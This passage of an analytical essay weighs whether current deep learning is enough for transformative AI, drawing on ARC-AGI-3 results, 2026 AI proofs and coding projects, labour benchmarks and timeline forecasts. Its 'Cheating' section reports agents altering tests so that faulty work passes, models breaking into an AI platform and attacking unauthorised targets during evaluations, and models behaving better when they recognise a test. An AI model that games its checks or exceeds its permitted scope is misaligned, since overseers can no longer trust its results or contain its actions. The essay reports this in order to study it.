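| Real understanding of language, with common sense | Follow long, loosely worded instructions on almost any subject | Pretraining on text, then training from human feedback | Arrived |
| Cumulative learning of concepts and theories | Build on their own notes and earlier work within a project, but their weights learn nothing from it | Notes, retrieval and compressed records of earlier steps | Partly arrived |
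| Discovery of abstract actions, for planning over long periods | Plan and carry out days of software work, but do much less in the physical world | Reinforcement learning on long tasks | Partly arrived |
| Management of their own thinking | Decide what to work out next, but can be poor at deciding what to remember | Reinforcement learning on chains of reasoning | Partly arrived |
| Learning new tasks as efficiently as people (Chollet) | Finish most levels of ARC's newest games in fewer actions than a typical player | Reasoning training, plus memory between steps | Arrived on the tests |

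Russell considered long-range planning the most important of his four. In getAbstract's *Access to Much Greater Intelligence Will Be a Step-Change in Our Civilization*, he said that AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, could look 60 or more moves ahead, but driving to work takes tens of millions of small muscle decisions. People manage this by thinking at several levels at once, from a slight turn of the wheel to the whole journey. A robot would need to discover for itself that "standing up" is a useful action because it prepares it for walking, shaking hands or looking over a wall.

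Human text contains names for thousands of useful actions, such as "write a test" or "call the supplier", so a language model can learn them from text without having to discover them. This works well for office work and programming, which people have described at length, but less well for balance and grip, which people seldom put into words. The pattern in the table fits this explanation, although it would also fit a shortage of robot data.

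Russell thought the step might come at any time, "just by putting some existing ideas together in the right way". Planning in software came roughly that way, from applying reinforcement learning to a pretrained transformer. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who summarised the book when it was new, could imagine powerful AI arising from learning alone, without the breakthroughs Russell described. Shah's guess has proved better for language and common sense, since both came from larger versions of an existing design.

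The two lists are evidence against a common argument for the middle reading, that if AI can't do something, doing it will take a new discovery. Well-informed people made that inference about language and common sense and were wrong. But the abilities that arrived first were presumably the easiest for existing methods, so some of the remaining ones could still need a new idea.

### ARC and memory between steps

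For years, larger pretraining did little to help models solve the first ARC puzzles, which use coloured grids. GPT-4o solved about 5% of them in 2024. At the end of that year, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored about 76% within the contest's spending limit. The improvement came from training a familiar kind of network in a new way.

The third version, ARC-AGI-3, consists of small turn-based games without instructions. The player has to explore, work out how the game behaves, guess the goal and plan a route to it. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored either 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness, the software that shows the model the state of the game and passes on its moves.

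In both cases Astra's weights stayed fixed, and it played the same set of games. The difference was in what it could carry from one step to the next:

- The Standard harness, which ARC Prize uses for every company's models, carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to write.
- The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's own features. It also keeps the model's hidden reasoning between requests, and it compresses the earlier parts of a long conversation so that the model can go on using them.

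The two headline scores come from different effort settings, which control how much the model reasons before it acts, so the full results give a fairer comparison.

| Reasoning effort | Provider Adapter harness | Standard harness | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.7% | 35.2% | 61.5 |
| Low | 98.0% | 17.5% | 80.5 |
| Medium | 98.4% | 38.6% | 59.8 |
| High | 99.9% | 54.8% | 45.1 |
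| Extra high | 98.4% | 59.3% | 39.1 |
| Maximum | 98.6% | 62.7% | 35.9 |

With its memory intact, Astra scored almost as well without extra reasoning as with the maximum. When it had only its notes, more reasoning helped a lot, but its scores stayed lower than with intact memory. The runs with intact memory also cost less, at about $17,000 to $23,500 each, compared with $26,000 to $50,000 for the runs with only notes. On games Astra solved under both conditions, it used 49% fewer tokens with its memory intact, presumably because it didn't have to work out the same things again.

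One odd result in the table is that, in the Standard harness, a little reasoning gave a worse score than none. This may be because a model with no hidden reasoning does its thinking in the visible notes, which the harness keeps, while a model with a little does it in hidden reasoning, which the harness discards. ARC Prize doesn't offer an explanation, and other causes are possible.

The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* seems too harsh in treating the lower score as the real one. OpenAI's software supplied no knowledge of the games, and a human player also remembers the previous move without writing it down. The lower score is still better for comparing companies, because every model gets the same interface. It also measures how well a model can judge what information it will need later, a useful ability at which Astra was mediocre.

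The comparison bears on the three readings mostly through memory, which Hassabis and others say may need a breakthrough. Here, a change in ordinary software removed nearly all of the shortfall. But the memory only has to last for one game. ARC-AGI-3 doesn't test whether a model that has played a hundred games is better at the next one a month later, which is the kind of improvement supporters of continual learning have in mind. The result therefore favours the strong reading for memory within a task, but it isn't evidence either way about learning across tasks.

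Astra's play also bears on the claim that AI needs explicit symbols or program search. Without being told to, Astra invented a compact notation for each game. In one game it recorded a plan as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", where the numbers stand for coloured mechanisms and their lengths. In another harness that let it run code, it wrote small programs for each game, such as a maze solver to which it added rules for combat and then a model of moving guards. Chollet and Marcus were right that symbols and programs help, but Astra used them without engineers building a symbolic component into the network, so these results count against the weak reading.

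ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than machines. It tested about 500 members of the public and, for each level, took the median number of actions among those who completed it. Astra, at maximum effort and with its memory preserved, needed fewer actions than this median on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. This comparison measures experience of the game, in line with Chollet's definition of intelligence, but leaves out the cost of computing. The human players received about $13 for each game they attempted.

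The games are much simpler than the real world. Each has fixed rules, a definite goal and no element of chance, so a player who understands a game can plan it through to the end. Some games are public, which lets developers train on similar ones, although the scores above come from games that ARC Prize keeps private. The foundation had said from the start that even a perfect score would not prove AGI.

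### Mathematics and software in 2026

Mathematics offers evidence of arrival that does not depend on anyone's choice of test. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He found it with Claude, Anthropic's AI. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, and Lean's community certified it the next day. A shorter version of 76,000 lines followed within a week, and the mathematician Michael Rubinstein confirmed both by computer.

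Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that Alpöge gave substantial guidance, steering the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof is therefore strong evidence that a model can go beyond an expert once it has a promising direction, but weaker evidence that it would have found that direction itself.

The invariant subspace problem is the better case for that. It asks whether every bounded linear operator on a separable, infinite-dimensional complex Hilbert space maps some closed subspace into itself, other than the zero subspace and the whole space. On 2 December Anthropic published a five-page paper, signed by Claude, with a counterexample. The blog *Matemáticas y sus fronteras* explains that an internal model found the argument, after which Anthropic's researchers confirmed it and a formal version passed computer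 proof checkers. People had posed the question decades earlier, but in the blog's account their part in the solution was mostly checking.

AI proofs also build on earlier human work. In October OpenAI released an AI proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. The outside experts who accepted the proof said that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier human work it builds on. Most mathematics builds on earlier work, so the result is no less of an achievement, but this human contribution would not be included in a count of prompts and corrections during the project.

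Some of the new work does more than recombine known steps. Scott Aaronson's essay *The Mathocalypse* reports that Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked for years on the Unique Games Conjecture, thinks OpenAI's proof of it introduces a completely new construction. This weakens the suggestion that deep learning cannot create new concepts, but it doesn't show whether a model can tell which new concepts are worth pursuing without a famous problem to aim at.

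Progress in formal proof has also been fast from one model to the next. In September, dozens of Claude agents under one researcher wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the company's November model took 30 hours, about a ninth as long, although a finished proof already existed by then.

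Software engineering offers similar evidence. Jarred Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* describes how Claude moved a program of about 535,000 lines from Zig to Rust in 11 days, with one engineer supervising. GitHub rebuilt the software that runs its Copilot agent as more than 800,000 lines of Rust in about three and a half months, with one engineer leading most of the work and a team in support. According to *The Codebase Rewrite is Back*, from the newsletter Engineer's Codex, the engineer said the AI cost about $120,000 and thought the job would once have taken a whole team a year or two.

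In both projects, a computer could check the results, which is not possible for most work. When a team rewrites a program, the old version already defines what the new one should do, and engineers can run the two side by side to find errors. Lean similarly checks a mathematician's proofs. These achievements fit the strong reading well, since it predicts that success will come first where a computer can check the result. It is less clear how far they carry over to work without such checks.

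### Paid work

The Remote Labor Index measures this more directly. According to The Decoder, it contains 240 real freelance projects from 358 freelancers, worth $144,000 in total. Human judges compare the AI's work with a paid professional's, and the score is the share of projects in which the AI's is at least as good.

The best agent scored 2.5% when the index came out in October 2025. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports later scores of 4.17% for Claude Opus 4.6, 8.3% for Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Fable 5. The Decoder reports 16.1% for Fable 5. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2 at high effort, and about 21% for both Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

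The best score doubled about four times in thirteen months. Some of this gain came from better software around the models, which the Center for AI Safety upgraded for its later tests. None of it seems to have required a new architecture or a new kind of learning. Critics can no longer cite the 2.5% score as a sign that deep learning lacks something essential for real work, as they could have in 2025.

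The remaining 59% could be different in kind. If those failures come from poor visual perception of design or from dropped requirements, the next few models should remove many of them. A project that every generation of models fails, even as similar projects are solved, would be better evidence for a missing idea. A single average can't reveal such projects, so results for individual projects would be more useful for choosing between the three readings than the next headline score.

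### Work inside the AI companies

Unlike freelance projects, much of the work inside a company comes without a written brief. In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported that AI wrote most of its production code, but that about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute (covered by Decrypt in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*). The figure covers a single period, so it can't show whether the share is falling. It also counts a programmer who types one sentence of direction the same as one who rewrites half the change.

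In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, the writer Ramez Naam compares figures OpenAI has published over time with a well-known benchmark from the evaluation organisation METR. The benchmark measures the length of task an AI can complete, based on how long the task would take a skilled person. At an 80% success rate, this length rose from a few seconds in early 2020 to about four hours in early 2026. Forecasters extend the trend to later models using those models' scores on general capability indexes.

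In the companies' own data, AI could handle only much shorter tasks at the same 80% success rate, around 9 minutes long at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Naam had already raised the OpenAI figure to allow for researchers setting ambiguous or impossible tasks and for malfunctioning tools. The benchmark-based estimates are about 6 hours for Google and 9 hours for OpenAI, which are 41 and 33 times longer.

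Part of the difference arises because METR uses the times of a generally skilled programmer, and a specialist who knows the field may be up to ten times faster. Even if the full factor of ten applied, the benchmark would still be too optimistic by a factor of three or four. Naam attributes much of the rest to the benchmark's tasks, which are tidier than real work because a program must be able to mark them right or wrong.

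This gap has not closed, even though scores on the Remote Labor Index have risen. Naam finds that the length of task AI could handle at OpenAI grew between June and October 2026, but much more slowly than extrapolations of the benchmark predicted, so the gap widened. Trust may explain part of this, because researchers who see a model succeed are likely to give it vaguer and harder tasks of the same length.

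The slow growth is the best evidence here for the middle reading. An employee who handles an ambiguous request well usually relies on months of experience with the same colleagues and code, and a model with fixed weights starts each job without it. If this missing experience explains the slow growth, continual learning, or a very good substitute, would improve workplace performance more than another increase in model size. But the cause could instead be too little training on messy tasks, and companies can supply that training. One way to test which explanation is right would be to give agents complete records of a team's past work. A large improvement would favour Amodei's view that context is enough.

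Even if a gap of this size lasted, it would not refute the strong reading, which sets no date. It would mainly count against forecasts that assume the benchmark's task lengths apply to ordinary office work.

### Cheating

An agent that can finish a task may still take a forbidden shortcut, such as altering a test so that a faulty program appears to pass. Reinforcement learning can encourage this because it rewards whatever the grading procedure accepts. Whether developers can prevent such shortcuts matters more as progress depends more on this kind of training.

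The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in early December 2026, with results from 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1%, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. These are all large networks trained in broadly similar ways, so such wide differences suggest that the details of training affect cheating more than anything inherent in deep learning does.

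The rate can also fall quickly between generations. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a security test in July 2026, OpenAI built an evaluation of whether a model will exceed its permitted scope when a task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol, tested without OpenAI's product safeguards, attacked an unauthorised target 48% of the time, while GPT-6 Astra never did.

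A fall from 48% to zero on one test is less reassuring than it looks, because OpenAI knew which failure it wanted to remove, and a model may avoid that failure without learning the general rule behind it. Models can also behave better when they recognise a test. Gray Swan's separate scenarios are therefore a useful check, and in them the later Astra model still cheated in about one run in 125. At that rate, an agent that takes thousands of jobs a day would cheat several times a day, and someone would need to catch the cheating.

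Ordinary training is clearly reducing the problem, as the strong reading predicts. Marcus's ninth limit still holds, though, because he asked for answers that people could fully trust. A company can often tolerate a small error rate if it knows where to look for errors, but cheating is harder to manage than most errors because the result is made to look correct.

### Robots

Robots remain the clearest gap between what people do easily and what AI does, but they have improved over the past two years.

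In April 2025 the company Physical Intelligence showed a robot tidying kitchens and bedrooms in homes it had never been in. The model controlling it, π0.5, began as a network pretrained on images and text, then learned from recordings of robots. It performed better as the number of training homes grew, and with about 100 it did nearly as well as a version trained in the test homes themselves. One would expect this if robots mainly lack data. The robot still made frequent mistakes, and tidying a room is a forgiving task because the robot can try again.

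General models are also getting better at this kind of work. Anthropic reports substantial progress on robotics evaluations for Fable 5.2, a model it presents mainly as a tool for coding, finance and science. If such a model improves at controlling robots as a by-product, skill with text and images carries over to the physical world more than LeCun's argument suggests. But good evaluation results are still some way from a robot that can work unsupervised in a kitchen.

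LeCun's own approach is improving too, and the 2026 version of V-JEPA was better at grasping. Both lines of work keep deep networks and gradient descent, so neither gives the weak reading much support. The disagreement is over whether the existing recipe needs a new training objective. The best evidence would come from giving both kinds of model the same robot data and comparing them on tasks that last for hours, with no person supplying the intermediate steps.

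It is uncertain how much transformative AI depends on machines that can do physical work. A system that couldn't do any, but did most research and office work, could still change society a great deal, and it might help engineers design better robots. But the agricultural and industrial revolutions changed how people produced food and goods. For AI to match them in the same way, people or machines would have to do the physical work, and in late 2026 people still do most of it.

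## How long a missing idea would take to find

People who think AI needs another discovery often conclude that AGI must be far away. The blogger Scott Alexander disputed this in May 2026, in Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*. He granted for the sake of argument that LLMs can never become AGI, then asked how large the missing idea would have to be and how often ideas of that size come along. He listed these landmarks on the way to today's LLMs:

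- 1950s: neural networks
- 1967: the multi-layer perceptron, a network with extra layers between input and output
- 2010: modern deep learning
- 2017: the transformer and the LLM
- 2022: training from human feedback, and chatbots
- 2024: written-out reasoning, with more computing for each answer

Alexander treats the list as a family tree and asks where AGI would branch off. On the middle reading, AGI descends from deep learning but needs something as important as the 2017 entry, while on the weak reading it needs something as important as the 2010 entry.

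### Lindy's law

Alexander estimates the wait by applying Lindy's law to the gap between one advance and the next. The law is a rule of thumb that whatever has lasted a certain time will probably last about as long again.

The rule follows from assuming that the present is equally likely to fall anywhere in that gap. Suppose t years have passed since the last advance, and call the share of the gap already over f. The whole gap then lasts t/f years. The next advance comes within x years if the whole gap is no longer than t + x, which means that f must be at least t/(t + x). Since f is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1, the chance is

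1 − t/(t + x) = x/(t + x)

Nine years have passed since the transformer, so the chance of an equally large advance within three years is 3/(3+9), or 25%, and the chance within nine years is 50%. Deep learning is sixteen years old, so the chance of an advance as large as that one reaches 25% after about five years and 50% after sixteen. Alexander concludes that even people who are sure AGI needs a new paradigm should give it a 25% chance of arriving in the next three to five years, about when believers in LLMs expect AGI.

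The same formula gives a 25% chance that the next transformer-sized advance is more than 27 years away, and a 10% chance that it is more than 81 years away. Alexander's argument works against people who use a missing idea as a reason to ignore AGI for now, but it doesn't show that the idea will come soon.

The answer also depends heavily on the choice of landmark. The table uses 2026 as the present and adds two landmarks that Alexander left out, AlexNet and backpropagation.

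| Most recent comparable advance | Years since | 25% chance within | Chance within 3 years | Chance within 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written-out reasoning (2024) | 2 | 8 months | 60% | 83% |
| Human feedback (2022) | 4 | 16 months | 43% | 71% |
| Transformer (2017) | 9 | 3 years | 25% | 53% |
| AlexNet (2012) | 14 | 4.7 years | 18% | 42% |
| Modern deep learning (2010) | 16 | 5.3 years | 16% | 38% |
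| Backpropagation (1986) | 40 | 13 years | 7% | 20% |
| Multi-layer perceptron (1967) | 59 | 20 years | 5% | 14% |

The date the formula gives depends mostly on how big one thinks the missing idea is, and very little on whether deep learning began in 2010 or 2012. Sutton's plan to redesign how networks learn might suggest that the idea is as basic as backpropagation. Khoja and Hiscott expect continual learning to need an idea only as big as the step to reasoning models.

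People also disagree about which advances were large. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted curves to four measures of AI ability and found strong evidence of acceleration in three, driven by reasoning models. The 2024 entry might therefore be as important as the transformer in its effects, though it required a much smaller change to the network. Someone making the list in 2017 would probably have chosen the game-playing agents that Clark describes in Burry and colleagues. The next landmark could likewise be in a paper that people have already read and considered unimportant.

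Past gaps are a weak test of the rule. In 1977, ten years after the multi-layer perceptron, the rule would have given a 50% chance of another landmark by 1987. The next one on Alexander's list came in 2010, 33 years after 1977, but the rule would have given a 23% chance of a wait that long. The rule spreads its probability so widely that almost no single outcome could count strongly against it.

### Whether the next advance is the right one

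Lindy's law estimates when any large advance will arrive, but transformative AI might need a particular one. If someone found a much better way for robots to learn to grip, that would be a large advance, but models might still be unable to learn on the job. Transformative AI might also need more than one advance; Hassabis has put the number at one or two.

A simple model shows how much this matters. Suppose large advances arrive at random, at a constant average rate of one every nine years. Over a period of y years, the average number is n = y/9, and the standard formulas for random arrivals give

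chance of at least one = 1 − e^(−n)

chance of at least two = 1 − e^(−n) × (1 + n)

For three years, n is one third, so the chance of at least one advance is 28%, close to the Lindy figure, but the chance of at least two is only about 4%. If transformative AI needs one advance and only half of all large advances would meet that need, the useful ones arrive once every eighteen years on average, and the chance of getting one within three years falls to 15%.

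Over ten years, the chance of at least one advance is 67% and the chance of at least two is about 30%. So someone who thinks two ideas are missing has good reason to doubt forecasts of transformative AI within the next three years, but much less reason to dismiss forecasts for the 2030s. The rate is a guess, because it is based on a nine-year gap that hasn't ended yet.

### Reasons for a shorter wait

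Alexander thinks Lindy's law overestimates the wait. Researchers tend to make the easy discoveries first, so later ones should take longer, but most fields also gain researchers as they grow. He thinks these effects usually cancel, leaving the time between advances roughly constant, and AI has gained researchers unusually fast. The added researchers shorten the wait less if most of them work on the same thing. Chollet complains that LLMs drew nearly everyone away from other approaches. Companies that earn their money from LLMs also have a strong incentive to hire people to improve them.

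A new idea might also become useful faster than the transformer did. Five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT, and Alexander says companies spent most of that time scaling up. The data centres now exist, so a lab that believed in a new method could quickly give it enough compute to train a network the size of a human brain. *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* lists other things that were ready when ChatGPT arrived, including vast amounts of digital text and office work that people already did on computers. A successor to the LLM could also use these.

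The advantage is greatest for a method that suits existing chips, as the transformer did. If a model's weights changed separately for each user, companies would lose much of what they save by serving everyone with one set of weights. A method that learned mainly from robots would need data that nobody has collected.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, emphasise the field's record of overcoming obstacles. In *Could LLMs advance all the way to superintelligence?*, from the book's website, they recall the old objection that LLMs think in a single pass and can't carry out long chains of reasoning. Models now write out such chains and go back over them. Yudkowsky and Soares don't claim that LLMs are the shortest route to superintelligence. They expect researchers to see the obstacles and work on them, and think another approach might succeed soon even if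 LLMs fail.

Their example is a good one, because researchers removed a limit that had looked like part of the design without replacing the transformer. But researchers had already overcome that obstacle, and such examples make a field look better than its full record would. By contrast, researchers have known about catastrophic forgetting since the 1980s, and large language models still keep the same weights after release.

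Alexander also argues that forecasters can extend the present trend even if LLMs will eventually stop improving. He says that when an old paradigm stopped turning more compute into better results, new ones let scaling continue. If LLMs stop improving, he expects a few months of confusion while the laboratories try proposals they already have, before progress resumes at the old rate.

This assumes that companies will notice when their current approach reaches a limit. If an important ability is missing, scores on most tests could keep rising, and nobody would have an urgent reason to switch. It also assumes that one of the existing proposals works at large scale. Existing ideas sometimes have, as most of AlexNet's design did. Alexander's two arguments also don't fit together well. If laboratories won't risk pursuing new paradigms while LLMs are improving, as he says, then the years since 2017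 are weak evidence of how long the search will take once it starts in earnest.

### Reasons for a longer wait

Ege Erdil, who helped measure algorithmic progress in image recognition, has argued that full automation is more likely to take decades than years. In a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he pointed out that large new abilities had come with enormous increases in compute and that AI still lacked several abilities most jobs require. Compute can't keep growing at the recent rate for long, because the cost would become too large a share of the economy.

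Slower growth in training compute could stretch the wait to decades. Suppose one further important ability requires a thousandfold increase in compute. If compute grows fivefold a year, that takes just over four years. If growth slowed to 1.3-fold a year, it would take about 26 years, and two such abilities in succession would take more than 50 years.

The weak point is the link between abilities and compute. Reasoning models appeared in 2024, and by late 2026 AI was settling famous open problems in mathematics, yet two years of fivefold annual growth in compute is only a 25-fold increase. Abilities are also as hard to count as Alexander's landmarks, since "mathematics" could be one ability or a dozen. Erdil's point about slowing compute growth is stronger, because a slowdown would delay the strong reading's route to transformative AI and leave researchers with less compute for testing new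 ideas.

The wait may also be longer because people can take a long time to recognise a correct idea. In *Terence Tao*, an interview with the mathematician, Patel gives the example of Copernicus, who put the Sun at the centre of the planets' orbits but assumed that the orbits were circles. His model made less accurate predictions than Ptolemy's older one, which had the Earth at the centre, so anybody judging the two by accuracy would have rejected the better idea. Tao adds that Kepler at first explained the spacing of the planets by fitting the five regular solids between their orbits, a theory that was beautiful but wrong.

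AI researchers can train a small model in hours, so they get feedback much faster than astronomers did. But small models can mislead them about methods that work best at large scale, and more than 25 years passed between the spread of backpropagation and AlexNet. If the missing idea resembles the brain-like algorithm that Byrnes expects, its early versions might seem unimpressive next to a mature LLM.

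### How much AI already speeds up the search

All these estimates assume that people do most of the searching. AI could shorten the wait considerably if it did much of the research itself. The best evidence on this comes from inside Anthropic, where METR staff studied the company's research from 12 August to 29 October 2026. The METR staff saw internal test scores and compute figures, and interviewed about 15 people.

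Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's conclusions (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI). METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the researchers would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3. In the main public measurement, which uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

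METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the current acceleration. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to AI but considered that share very uncertain. People still led the research and used AI mainly as an assistant.

The evidence has several weaknesses:

- The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement in real work.
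- Progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make 2026 look faster by comparison.
- Part of the acceleration appears only in models that Anthropic had not released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes three, which finished training between July and October.
- Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative from the public version.

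Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the removals in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said that revealing the causes of the speed-up would give other companies a roadmap, but accepted that outsiders would find METR's work harder to check. He also noted METR's conclusion that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

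That last point matters most for a missing idea. METR measured how fast scores rise on known kinds of task, and researchers can raise those scores by writing code faster, running more experiments and tuning existing methods. If AI also doubled the rate at which researchers discover large new ideas, the constant-rate model would give a 49% chance of at least one such advance within three years, up from 28%, and a 14% chance of at least two. If AI speeds up only the routine work, the original figures hardly change. Nobody has published a measurement that could show which case is closer to the truth.

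Google DeepMind reached a different conclusion in an October safety report on its model Gemini 4 Argon. The Russian technology site iXBT summarises the report in *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ* (2026). The company surveyed 12 senior managers and specialists and found no significant overall acceleration of its AI research. Staff handed 11.9% of code changes entirely to an agent in September, up from 7.5% in April, but people still chose the research directions, designed the experiments and diagnosed problems in training.

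DeepMind's measurements are closer to METR's than the conclusions suggest. DeepMind's internal index, based on 92 tests, rose 30% faster after 1 April 2026 than before (0.118 points a month, compared with 0.091), which is near the bottom of METR's range for Anthropic. The difference was not statistically significant, but the data don't rule out a modest acceleration. DeepMind attributed Argon's above-trend score to more investment and compute rather than help from AI.

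Six weeks later its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, sounded much more confident. Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief* (2026) reports that he credited advances in recursive self-improvement with faster development and better performance. Mathur (2026), in *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*, adds that he promised to keep people overseeing the process. Neither account of the interview gives a new measurement, so the October report is better evidence about the size of the effect at Google, though things may have changed in the six weeks between, when Google released another model, Neon.

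### Forecasts of an automated researcher

METR's findings led several forecasters to expect much faster progress. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, tries to predict when a "Superhuman AI Researcher" will arrive. A company would have one when it would rather rely on AI with no human researchers than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, wrote that they all now expected this in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI would be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

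One estimate, based on METR's figures, is that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast. Scores were rising 1.9 times as fast as before, and the estimate attributes 80% of the extra 0.9, or about 0.7, to AI. Three months earlier, even the model settings that predicted the fastest progress had given less than a 4% chance of reaching 1.7 times by November.

Lifland and colleagues then extrapolated in several ways. Extending the recent improvement in research taste, the ability to judge which ideas and experiments are worth pursuing, gave July or September 2027. Extending the productivity gains that staff report gave mid-2028. The group's full model, restricted to runs that matched METR's estimate, gave February 2027. Most of these methods use data from the same company over the same short period, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The productivity reports are particularly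 weak. Anthropic's staff estimated that they work about 12 times faster with the latest model, but Infobae notes that METR gave these casual polls very little weight.

The group's forecasts have also changed often. Its April 2025 scenario had AI taking over its own development in 2027. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* reports that by the end of that year Daniel Kokotajlo, the project's leader, had moved to around 2030, and that the group's model put superintelligence in 2034. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) brought forward the date for automating programming, which Kokotajlo moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported in August that their dates had hardly changed. By November, Lifland had moved the median for the superhuman researcher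 from about 2030 to 2027. Forecasters should respond to new evidence, but this change of about three years came from a single company report, and the next report could reverse it.

Dwarkesh Patel changed his mind in the same direction. He had earlier estimated a 60% chance of AGI by 2040, according to Limitless Podcast. On 13 November 2026, he said that AI as good as the best human AI researchers was a couple of years away, or possibly only months (Buntz, *As AI bubble talk grows, Dwarkesh Patel predicts recursive self-improvement*). The Long Game quotes his prediction that AI will match the best human experts in every field by 2030. Mowshowitz was more cautious about the near term. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and thought some people were overreacting to METR's findings.

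These forecasts extend the progress of existing methods to the point where AI can do research better than people. They assume that those methods are enough for research, so they don't settle whether an idea is missing. If the methods are enough, AI systems could look for whatever else transformative AI needs, and the wait might be short even on the middle reading. If good research itself requires the missing idea, such as a way to judge which new concepts are fruitful, progress would stop before AI could do that research. Atlantico's *DeepMind et l'abduction manquante* (2026) reported in July that DeepMind researchers doubted current models could take this kind of step in science, known as abduction, from puzzling facts to a new explanation for them. The autumn's proofs weaken that doubt more for mathematics than for choosing a new direction in AI research.

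### What many agents add

A company with an AI that was good at research could run thousands of copies of it. OpenAI used about 10,000 agents at once in the 88-hour run that solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize question about the equations of fluid flow. Naam, who compared the benchmarks with the companies' own data, doubts that running so many agents helps as much with new ideas as it seems to.

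The disagreement concerns how much research output grows when the number of researchers doubles. Naam cites a model by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson in which twice as many researchers write twice as many papers, and another by Alan Chan and colleagues in which doubling research labour makes software improve 2.6 times as fast. If output instead grows as a power of the number of researchers, the exponent determines how many more a company needs:

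| Exponent | Researchers needed to double the output |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2 times as many |
| 0.5 | 4 times as many |
| 0.2 | 32 times as many |
| 0.1 | 1,024 times as many |

Naam finds even weaker returns on hard problems in the clearest experiments with larger teams of agents. The gains were logarithmic or worse, so each tenfold increase in agents added no more than the previous one. More agents solved many separate problems faster but did much less to make harder problems solvable.

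He also points to data from OpenAI, where researchers used 124 times as many tokens each but ran only 1.6 times as many experiments. If the number of experiments follows a power law in tokens, the exponent is about 0.1. This comparison doesn't account for the quality of the experiments, and a shortage of chips may have limited their number more than a shortage of AI labour did. But as Erdil argued, a shortage of chips would also hold back a larger population of AI researchers. Anthropic's staff report 12-fold gains, while METR estimates a doubling for the company, and this difference may have a similar cause.

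Naam thinks self-sustaining improvement will probably require conceptual breakthroughs, and that without them today's feedback from AI to AI research is five to ten times too weak. He acknowledges that the experiments are few and imperfect. The economist Noah Smith, who republished the essay, points out that the experiments also hold the model fixed while adding copies of it, whereas companies replace their models every few months. He wonders how much the limits on swarms matter while models keep improving so steadily.

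How much the copies shorten the wait depends partly on what kind of idea is missing. Some variation on ordinary training that nobody has tried at the right scale might let a model retain what it learns on the job. Thousands of copies could divide up the candidate variations and test them, provided the company had enough chips. The copies would help much less if researchers first had to realise they were measuring the wrong thing, because each copy would start with the same assumptions and try to improve the same score.

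## How hindsight distorts judgements of progress

Most arguments about what AI still lacks rely on the field's history, so they can be distorted by what psychologists call hindsight bias: people who know how events turned out tend to overestimate how predictable they were. Scott Alexander, for example, chose his landmarks in 2026, when he already knew which ideas had led to today's LLMs. Hindsight bias can make deep learning's success look inevitable, which makes the endgame claim seem stronger, and it can make past critics look more foolish than they were.

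### Fischhoff's experiments

The best-known evidence comes from a 1975 paper by the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff, which a medical journal reprinted as *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003). He gave students in Israel a passage of about 150 words on a war that began in 1814 between the British in India and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Some facts in the passage favoured the British and others favoured the Gurkhas. The Gurkhas had only about 12,000 men, but the mountains suited their way of fighting, and the British officers learned caution only after some sharp defeats.

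One group of students read a passage and estimated the probability of four outcomes without knowing which had occurred. Four other groups read the same passage with an extra sentence that presented one outcome as the true one, a different outcome for each group. The British actually won, so three of these groups received false information.

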